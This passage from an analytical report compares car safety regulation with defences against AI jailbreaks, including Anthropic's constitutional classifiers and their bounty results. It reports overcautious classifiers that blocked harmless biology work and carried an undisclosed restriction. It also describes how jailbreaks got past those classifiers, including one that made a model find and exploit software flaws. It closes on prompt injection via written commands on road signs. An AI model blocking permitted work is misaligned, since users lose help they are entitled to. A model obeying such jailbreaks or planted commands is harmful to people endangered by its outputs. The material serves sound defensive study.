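Newer documents narrow the gap somewhat. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) reviewed nine standards, technical reports and laws, and concluded that they don't fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. They consider ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the most comprehensive guide to the risks of machine learning in cars, and note that it recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. Its published scope covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors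 and random hardware errors, but doesn't mention attackers. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, goes further. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerability as a problem and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously.

Whether robustness testing would catch an attack like the tape depends on who chooses the tests. A manufacturer could test thoroughly with randomly dented traffic cones and never try one like the cone Cao and colleagues designed to fool both sensors.

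### The threat list in UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has legal force, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), an authority first checks how a manufacturer manages cyber security and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It then assesses each vehicle type. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test the protections before approval. Once the cars are on the road, it must continually monitor them for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

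An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider, from dishonest staff to infected USB sticks. It has no entry for altered signs, patches or projected images. Entry 4.1 covers false messages, such as fake satellite-positioning signals, and entry 16.3 covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. The closest entry to these visual attacks is probably 32.1, which includes manipulating the information a sensor collects. Its example is using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor.

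The drafters had considered that a sensor could be deceived from outside, as the magnet example shows. But the remedy listed for 32.1 is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does nothing about a poster on a public road. The remedy for false messages is to verify that each one is authentic. A radio message can carry a digital signature for the car to check, but an ordinary road sign and the text in a prompt injection have no such signature.

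According to one note in the annex, manufacturers could counter manipulated sensor data with a cross-check, "correlating the data from different sources of information". However, the note appears beside entries on falsified mileage and tampered diagnostic records, where the likely culprit is an owner or a dealer.

It is therefore arguable whether the regulation covers a patch. Manufacturers must consider the listed threats and "any other relevant risk", and after almost a decade of published attacks it is hard to call this risk irrelevant to a car that steers by camera. But the regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a manufacturer could reply that a poster on the asphalt threatens no component. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a listed threat, but for an unlisted one it would first have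 to establish that the risk is relevant.

The list may change. In September 2026 the UN working group on vehicle cyber security invited its members to consider a general refresh of the annex, according to minutes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rule-making. If the annex added deceptive objects, every manufacturer would have to document a response, even if some stated only that the risk was low.

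### One sticker, two analyses

The assessed risk depends partly on the method. Pavlitska and colleagues analyzed the weaknesses of neural networks using both the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434. In one of their examples, a sticker on a vehicle makes another car's perception software detect an empty road.

A hazard analysis starts with what the system is supposed to do, here detecting the objects around the car. The analyst works out how the system could fail and in which driving situations the failure could hurt someone, then assigns three ratings. Severity, from S0 to S3, is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in that situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily a driver or someone else could still prevent the harm. The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from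 A to D, with D requiring the strictest development process. The lowest combinations of ratings receive no level.

Pavlitska and colleagues rate controllability for crafted inputs as C3, the worst class, because a car with Level 4 automation or above doesn't rely on a driver to take over. If severity is also in the worst class, which seems right for a car that doesn't see the vehicle ahead, the result depends entirely on exposure:

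| Exposure | Roughly how often drivers meet the situation | Safety level |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Less than once a year | A |
| E2 | A few times a year | B |
| E3 | Once a month or more | C |
| E4 | On almost every journey | D |

The level depends on how the analyst defines the situation. Following another vehicle happens on almost every journey, so that definition gives level D. If the analyst narrows it to following a vehicle with an adversarial sticker, the result is level A or no level, because as far as anyone knows this has happened only in experiments.

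The first reading is the one intended in ISO 26262. Exposure describes the driving situation, not how often the system fails in it, so the sticker is just one possible cause of a missed vehicle. Pavlitska and colleagues include the crafted input in the description of the hazard itself, which makes the second reading seem natural. The first is safer because it requires strict development even if no attack ever occurs, but it doesn't help an engineer divide a budget between stickers and fog.

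A threat analysis first identifies an asset to protect, which here is the integrity of the perception system's outputs. The threat scenario is an attacker's sticker. Pavlitska and colleagues rate its impact as high, because the car could crash, and its feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get physically close. They therefore rate the overall risk as high and recommend reducing it through adversarial training and testing for physical robustness. They rate an attack that uses an out-of-place object as low in feasibility, because monitoring could detect it, and its overall risk as medium.

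They acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement, not based on incident data or an expert panel. "Medium" also covers a wide range. ISO/SAE 21434 offers a more detailed way to rate feasibility, using the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment an attack needs. McAfee's tape and the dirty road patch both require physical proximity, but the patch also requires detailed knowledge of the software and many metres of printed material, so an analyst should probably not give them the same rating.

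A feasibility rating also goes out of date when someone publishes a working attack pattern. The first person to design the pattern may need months and a research laboratory, but an attacker who has the published file needs only a printer.

### Estimating attacks that have not happened

Threat analysts rate feasibility instead of exposure because they have no good way to estimate how often people will attack. With accidents, even a complete absence of events is informative. Suppose a fleet drives n kilometres without a certain kind of accident, and the chance p of one is the same in every kilometre. The highest value of p that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, comes from:

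(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 100 million kilometres without such an accident, the true rate is probably no more than three per 100 million kilometres. This is a sensible way to estimate the risk from leaves, because they will fall next autumn much as they did last autumn.

The same calculation gives the same number for sticker attacks, but it wrongly assumes that the chance of an attack is constant. The rate could stay at zero for years and then jump within a week if someone posts a printable pattern or robotaxis become unpopular in one city. Attacks would also cluster, since a pattern that fools one car is likely to fool every car running the same software. Past mileage shows that attackers haven't been interested so far, but it is poor evidence of what they could do if they were.

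Engineers can still estimate part of the exposure. If an altered sign stands on a road that carries 10,000 cars a day, and 2% of them have the vulnerable software, 200 vulnerable cars will pass it each day. Multiplying that by the chance of a misreading and the chance that a misreading causes a crash gives the expected number of crashes per day from that sign. This estimate can help a manufacturer decide how quickly to respond to the first attack, but it doesn't predict how many attacks will occur.

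Jailbreaks are easier to count, because people attempt them constantly and a developer that hosts its model can search its logs. But the developer can find only the attempts it recognises, and the successes it misses matter most. The rate also jumps when a universal jailbreak spreads, so even a developer that knows a lot about ordinary jailbreakers may be unable to predict the effect of the next good method.

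### What an approval shows

Under Regulation 155, the authority checks the manufacturer's documents and then tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the security measures it documented. The authority tests only a sample, chosen mainly from the risks rated as high. For example, if a manufacturer documented that its vehicles compare signs with map data to detect altered ones, the tester could alter a sign with tape and see whether the check worked. The tester would have no measure to verify if the manufacturer had instead rated altered signs as a low risk and documented none.

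Approval is therefore good evidence that a company has a working security process and has considered the listed threats, but weak evidence about any particular patch. The manufacturer must do "appropriate and sufficient" testing before approval, but the regulation doesn't say how skilled the testers must be or how long they should try. Skill and time decided the results for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, most of which had passed their designers' own tests.

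The continuing duties may do more good than the first check. Manufacturers have to deal with new threats within a "reasonable timeframe", and the authority can withdraw an approval. But manufacturers have to notice an attack first, which is hard because a car that accepts a false sign records what looks like a normal reading. A manufacturer could find such cases by comparing readings across its fleet. If most of its cars read 35 at a certain spot and one model reads 85, something is wrong with the sign or with that model.

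Countries recognise one another's approvals, so a lenient authority could weaken the system for all of them. Each authority must therefore share its assessment methods and criteria with the others before its first approval, and they have 14 days to comment. A manufacturer can have its security process certified by one authority and its car approved by another. Germany wants to require the same authority for both, and Britain has drafted guidance to support the change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, industry groups oppose the requirement because it would mean repeated approvals of the same process, and the working group had reached no consensus by September 2026. The German proposal has merit because an authority that sees both the process and the car is more likely to notice when they don't match.

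### The new rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two parallel versions. One is a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval, and the other is a global technical regulation that countries can build into their own systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But the legal notice for the UN Regulation, issued by the United Nations (2026) on 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of them object.

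The new rules depend less on a list of threats than on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers must combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and their system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

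The comparison with a careful driver covers deceived sensors better than any threat list does, because most physical-world attacks fool machines but not people. A careful driver would read McAfee's sign as 35 and wouldn't see an infrared spot at all, so a car fooled by either would have done worse than that driver. The comparison is less useful for projected pedestrians, since a careful driver might brake for one too.

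An assessor would still have to think of testing altered signs. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) proposes judging how complete a manufacturer's tests are by operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules. An altered sign could count as a type of scenario, but nothing in the list would prompt anyone to include one. The guidance would also let assessors run confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, so they could test a sign altered with tape.

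The global rules seem to rely on existing regulation for cyber security. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle-security company, describes them as making cyber security a duty throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with Regulation 155. If so, the gap in the older threat list would also matter for driverless cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which manufacturers would report any cyber security threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit. When a car brakes for a false sign, its control unit is working properly, so the manufacturer might have no reason to report an attack that only startled the passengers. If the car crashed, the manufacturer would probably have to report the crash. The UN's cyber security group has agreed to review this part of the global rules.

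Manufacturers and consumer advocates in the United States complained that the January 2026 draft didn't explain how to measure a competent and careful driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most car makers in the country, said the standard "lacks objective measurement criteria". Consumer Reports (2026), which tests products and campaigns for buyers, also asked for objective criteria.

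Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about who should judge safety cases. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, steps in mainly once cars are on the road. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent evaluates them. The Alliance replies that judging a company's internal processes is subjective, and that third-party review doesn't change this. The Alliance is right that an outside reviewer also has to use judgement, but the reviewer has less to gain from a generous verdict and can ask about attacks that the manufacturer would prefer not to discuss.

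The United States can take a different approach from other countries. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin a process to adopt all or part of the global regulation, but can decline if it gives its reasons. Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* that Britain will add its own authorisation and licensing under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

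### A safety case for refusals

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of argument to jailbreaks. A hypothetical developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the risk from misuse of an AI assistant low. It pays a red team, people who attack a system to test it, to get answers to forbidden requests, and estimates how much effort this takes. It then enters the estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how far the extra effort would discourage or delay real offenders. If the remaining risk is below a threshold set in advance, the developer can argue that releasing the assistant is acceptable. It keeps updating the effort estimate after release, so that a new jailbreak shows up as a rise in the estimated risk.

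A much simplified version of the uplift calculation is:

added harm = attempts × (chance of success with the assistant − chance without it) × harm per success

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain crime and one in 1,000 would succeed without help. If one in 100 would succeed with unrestricted help from the assistant, there would be ten successes instead of one, so the assistant adds nine. If safeguards prevent 90% of these people from getting any help, it adds only 0.9.

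Now suppose that someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone until the developer fixes it. If attempts are spread evenly over the year and the fix takes two weeks, the number of added successes is:

0.9 × 50/52 + 9 × 2/52 ≈ 1.2

If the fix takes six months, the result is about five. Reporting only the 90% would leave out most of the difference between these two outcomes, so a good safety case needs evidence of how fast the developer responds as well as how strong its safeguards are.

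The number of attempts has the same weakness as exposure in a car's hazard analysis, because the developer has to rely largely on expert opinion. But the argument handles feasibility better than the threat analysis does. Pavlitska and colleagues rated feasibility as "medium", while Clymer and colleagues would have the developer measure it in hours of work by people trying to succeed. A car maker could do the same by paying a team to spend a month trying to make a car misread signs, and putting the time to the first success in its safety case.

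Such a measurement still errs in the developer's favour. If the quickest attack a red team finds takes 40 hours, the quickest possible attack takes 40 hours or less, and someone outside the team may already know it. The developer can reduce the error with more attackers, more time and larger rewards, but can't remove it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* in 2025. It recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards have to achieve and against whom. The developer should then describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they meet the requirement, plan further assessments after release, and explain why all this is sufficient. A developer that sets the requirement before testing can't choose one to fit its results.

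### Who can stop a release

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The code requires safeguards to be robust under adversarial pressure and gives jailbreaking, the main attack on language models, as an example. Regulation 155, by contrast, doesn't name the main attack on cameras. Companies that sign the code send the Commission a report on each model's risks and safeguards and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test the model. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

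Developers don't need permission to release a model. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

US federal arrangements are voluntary. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards are set.

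| Arrangement | Who judges | Main evidence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | A national approval authority | Documents and sample tests | Can block sales beforehand and withdraw approval later |
| US vehicle rules | The manufacturer, then the federal regulator | Self-certification, then crash and defect reports | Can force a recall after sale |
| EU AI Act | The developer, then the Commission | Risk reports, adversarial tests, incident reports | Can restrict or withdraw a model after release |
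| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, if a developer gives it access | Its own tests and the developer's evidence | None |
| White House agreement | An auditor that the developer hires | The developer's internal controls | None, because the agreement is voluntary |

A vehicle approval authority can refuse to approve a car before it harms anyone, but may never ask whether a sticker could fool the car's perception system. The Commission does ask about jailbreaks, but usually acts only once a model is in use. Approval before release, even with a better list of threats, would help less for a language model that the developer hosts than it does for a car. Tests of the model's safeguards in March would reveal little about a jailbreak invented in April, and a three-year certificate would be out of date for most of its term. Frequent testing, short deadlines for fixes and the power to suspend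 a service would probably achieve more.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, neither a fine nor an order to restrict access would remove the copies people have already downloaded. If regulators adopted the car authority's power to refuse approval in advance, it would therefore make the most difference for models with published weights. The test would also have to be harder than the one for a hosted model, to account for people retraining the model.

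## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers as a tested jailbreak defence

Constitutional classifiers are safeguards that Anthropic trains from a written list of rules. They are probably the best-documented jailbreak defence in commercial use, because Anthropic has published how they work, their drawbacks and how long people took to beat them. The first versions covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and left everything else to the model's refusal training.

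### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original design, which starts with a "constitution", a plain-English document that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products, which helps keep the classifier from blocking everything that mentions chemicals.

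A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers in every category. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless requests from contractors to reduce false alarms. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the rules and generate new examples, so they don't have to wait to collect them from real misuse.

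Two classifiers learn from these examples. The input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens with a label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises:

λ · N + the sum, from t = 1 to T, of B(y, p_t)

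Here p_t is the estimate after t tokens, and B is a penalty that grows as p_t moves away from y. N measures how badly the classifier predicts ordinary text. Including it with weight λ helps prevent overfitting.

When p_t passes a threshold, the system stops the answer midway. Users can therefore read each answer as it appears, without waiting for the system to check the whole text. But they may see the beginning of a harmful answer, so the classifier has to recognise early that an answer is becoming harmful.

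### Two contests

Anthropic tested a prototype of the classifiers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 people, and 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000". None of the 113 submitted reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions.

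The prototype could not have been a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai site. The contest also exposed a fault outside the classifiers that testing them alone would have missed. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the system had been sending users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a response.

An improved version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. According to Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

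The 86% is high partly because Anthropic included many of the most effective known attacks in the first set of prompts. On a random tenth of the prompts from the HackerOne contest, a Claude model with only its refusal training gave harmful answers about 14% of the time. The prototype's input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The full reduction was about twentyfold on the first set and nearly thirtyfold on the second.

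Such averages don't show whether a persistent person would eventually get through. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that was borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

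Anthropic says 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. However, its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 as those who got past the classifiers on the first question, so more people presumably tried.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally try to fix any weakness it noticed. But according to the safeguards report, the classifiers in commercial use are smaller than those in the demonstration and are meant to raise fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to beat.

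### A cheaper screen that reads both sides

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit the division of work between the two classifiers, because an answer could look harmless to an output classifier that had not read the request. The researchers therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This increased the safeguard's compute use by half, so they looked for a way to screen most conversations with less compute.

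Their final system begins with an activation probe, which reads numbers that the model has already calculated. In the researchers' worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier. The system then decides by a weighted average:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

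The probe can be oversensitive without annoying users, because the exchanges it flags get a second check rather than a refusal. Averaging its score with a separate classifier's also helps, because their judgements overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

The researchers made two changes to the way a probe learns. They averaged its score z over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't stop an answer:

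z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

The other change deals with harmful answers that begin innocently. Suppose two answers share an opening paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training labels the same paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to score it at about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead multiplied each token's penalty by a weight:

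w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / the sum, over all scored tokens s, of exp(z̄_s / τ)

Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so training no longer pushes up the scores of the harmless opening of a harmful answer. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it. The constant τ controls how much the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens.

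The researchers compared four systems by paying people to try to make them answer eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions, and as universal if it worked on all eight.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Ordinary traffic flagged |
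|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first zero in the universal column covers only the bounty programme. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two exchange classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools.

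The clearest gain is that the classifiers need less compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version.

The evidence for better security is weaker, because a rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain. If the first and last systems in the table were equally easy to break, a result at least as favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time, even if the queries were independent.

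Anthropic also advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, but the older design in the table flagged only 0.073% of traffic. The fall is about a third when measured from that figure, and two of the systems flagged even less than the final one. The final rate is still low, at 500 flags per million queries. It comes from a month in which the system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in "shadow" mode, recording its decisions without enforcing them.

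Cunningham and colleagues also measured how two successful attacks affected the accuracy of Claude Opus 4, a stronger model than those in *The Jailbreak Tax*. On difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. These are losses of 56% and 34% by the formula in *The Jailbreak Tax*, so the loss had not disappeared by 2025.

### Hours of attack and hours of driving

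The safeguards report estimates that each of the four winners of the public demonstration needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Hours of effort are a natural measure for a defence that will probably fail eventually, because they give some idea of who could break it. A casual attacker may give up after an evening, but 50 hours is little more than one person's working week, which a criminal group or an intelligence service can easily spare.

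Car makers also measure failures per hour, and Mobileye's target for sensing mistakes was one accident in a billion hours of driving. Attackers spent 1,736 hours on the final system in the table without finding a universal jailbreak. Dividing three by the number of hours, a standard rule for estimating an upper bound when no failures are seen, shows that this result is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 580 hours or so. An hour of red-teaming is closer to an hour spent designing a deceptive traffic cone than to an hour of ordinary driving, so these figures don't mean that the system is a million times less safe than a car.

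Driving hours can also be added together in a way that attackers' hours can't. A thousand cars driven for an hour each provide about as much evidence as one car driven for a thousand hours, if the roads are similar. But a thousand beginners who each try for an hour may never find a jailbreak that one expert finds in 50 hours. The public demonstration took about 3,700 hours of collective effort to produce one clear universal jailbreak, yet its individual winners needed about 50 hours each. A developer could make the same defence look much stronger by quoting only the larger figure.

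A jailbreak also takes far less effort once someone publishes the method, although later users may still have to adapt it. In the public demonstration, participants who had already got the model to answer seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, even with an automatic grader to help them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides some evidence from outside the companies. The institute's researchers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the expert time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The actual times can't be worked out from that factor alone, since a rise from ten minutes to just under seven hours is 40-fold, and so is a rise from one day to 40 days. The institute saw the increase only for certain models and kinds of request, so it doesn't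 show that jailbreaks are getting harder everywhere.

OpenAI also uses a two-stage screen. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage as a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation is about biology, and its second as a classifier that uses more compute to examine the content. Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts as well as for the subject. Nobody seems to have published a test of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's filters under the same conditions that counted the hours attackers needed to break each one, so nobody can rank them reliably on this measure.

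Human hours will probably become a less useful measure as attackers automate more of the work. The experts who beat the two exchange classifiers already used automated tools, which can run unattended. The number of queries may be a better measure, because a developer can detect or limit them. Participants in the test of the final system sent about 114 queries an hour. At that rate, finding the one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, would have required about 3,400 queries. An ordinary customer who sent thousands of prompts about nerve agents would be fairly easy to notice.

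### Finding a jailbreak and repairing it

The 2025 safeguards report describes three main ways of learning about a jailbreak before it causes harm. Anthropic offers between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. For someone who needs 50 hours, the top reward works out to $520 an hour, which is good pay for an honest researcher but may be less than a criminal buyer would offer. Anthropic has also run a bounty on undeployed classifiers to find some of their failures before customers depended on them.

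Anthropic also searches past conversations with larger classifiers, which can be more accurate because no user is waiting for an answer. It can test this monitoring on the bounty hunters because it knows they are trying to break the system. It can then count the successful attacks its monitors miss, which it can't do from ordinary logs. It also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen accounts.

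According to the report, Anthropic can often adjust or retrain the classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a jailbreak. Fixing a weakness in the basic design, as the exchange classifier did, may take weeks or months.

The best-known repair so far involved Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique had prompted the controls. Researchers at Amazon had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to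 exploit one.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check nationalities in real time. It then trained a classifier that the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got the model back the next day, 19 days after losing it. Those 19 days included talks with the government as well as engineering work, so they don't show how long the repair alone took.

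The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, not to adaptive attacks on the new classifier. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Even 19 days is fast for the car industry. Some car makers can update their cars' software wirelessly, but owners must take their cars to a garage for a hardware recall, and some never do. The 2016 Teslas that misread a taped speed sign got no fix.

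Car makers take longer to release a fix partly because they have to test it thoroughly first, since a hasty change that makes cars brake for no reason could kill someone. A bad classifier update mostly inconveniences users, and the developer can reverse it the same day. Car makers therefore couldn't safely match that speed just by copying the classifier developer's method.

Not every jailbreak needs an urgent repair. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates jailbreaks for cyberattacks from 0 to 4 on the basis of four questions:

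- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the method

Hours of red-teaming mainly help to answer the last question. A jailbreak that took 500 hours to find would still score zero on the draft scale if it only revealed what a search engine would. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe before the flaw became public in December 2021, but it would score zero now because every vulnerability scanner can detect the flaw. The scale is a useful addition to counting hours, but a developer that rates its own jailbreaks has an interest in low scores, so someone outside the company should check the ratings.

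### Narrow rules and harmless requests

The original classifiers did not address fraud, harassment or most other misuse. Even for the misuse they did address, Anthropic designed them around attackers who need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The safeguards report acknowledges that protection is weaker when a small amount of help is enough. The test results have the same limitation, because in the first contest nine reports contained sufficiently detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions, yet none counted as a universal jailbreak.

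Anthropic replies that it concentrated on the worst outcomes, as engineers do when they use a hazard analysis to decide which parts of a car need the strictest development. It can extend the rules when it identifies a new danger, but this tends to block more harmless requests. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, compared with an increase of 0.38 percentage points for chemical weapons alone.

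Fable 5 shows how disruptive classifiers can be. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. At launch they triggered in just under 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that the 2026 classifiers flagged, because a session can contain many queries, but nearly one session in twenty is a lot for a commercial product. When a classifier triggers, an older and less capable Claude model answers in place of Fable 5. This is less frustrating than a refusal, but it is a poor substitute for users who are paying for the better model.

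Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests. It sets the boundary well short of the dangerous material, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only content that is probably safe. The company calls this gap a safety margin and says the Amazon technique did not get beyond it. That is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, though the company also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

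Biologists were affected most, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts, described the permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about their lab results or study for an exam, but the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Professional researchers in those fields need verified access.

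The August update suggests that many of the earlier blocks came from crude rules and were not necessary for safety. The evidence would be more convincing if Anthropic had also published how many attacker hours the new classifier withstood. The company says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on dangerous content, but a classifier that blocks a narrower range of content could also be easier to get past.

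Users can at least work around a restriction they know about. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also had an undisclosed restriction on helping to develop advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, then apologised and made the restriction visible. A hidden restriction also affects users it doesn't block, because anyone who gets a weak answer has to wonder whether the restriction caused it.

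### When the user runs the model

A constitutional classifier is separate software on the developer's servers. If the developer publishes the model's weights, a user can run the model without the classifier and needs no jailbreak to get past it. A probe reads the model's own activations, but the user can leave it out just as easily.

Someone who can't get an answer from Fable 5 can also try an open model. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Moonshot is known for publishing its models' weights. Anthropic uses the comparison to argue that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. That seems right, but it also means that attackers could still do the same work after Fable 5 was repaired. A classifier on a hosted model prevents harm only where that model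 can do something dangerous that freely available models can't, and there are fewer such cases as open models improve.

The developer of an open model has to build protection into the weights. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge from a finished model. Sharma and colleagues note that such removal is often incomplete and that data filtering is less flexible than a classifier.

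## Written commands on road signs, and limits on what a deceived system can do

The stickers that fooled sign classifiers exploited how a neural network processes shapes and colours, and contained no written message. Some newer driving software includes a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input and can read words in front of the camera. An attacker may therefore only need to write a command on a piece of cardboard. A car with such a model has the same weakness as a chatbot that follows instructions planted in a web page.

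### Language models in cars and robots

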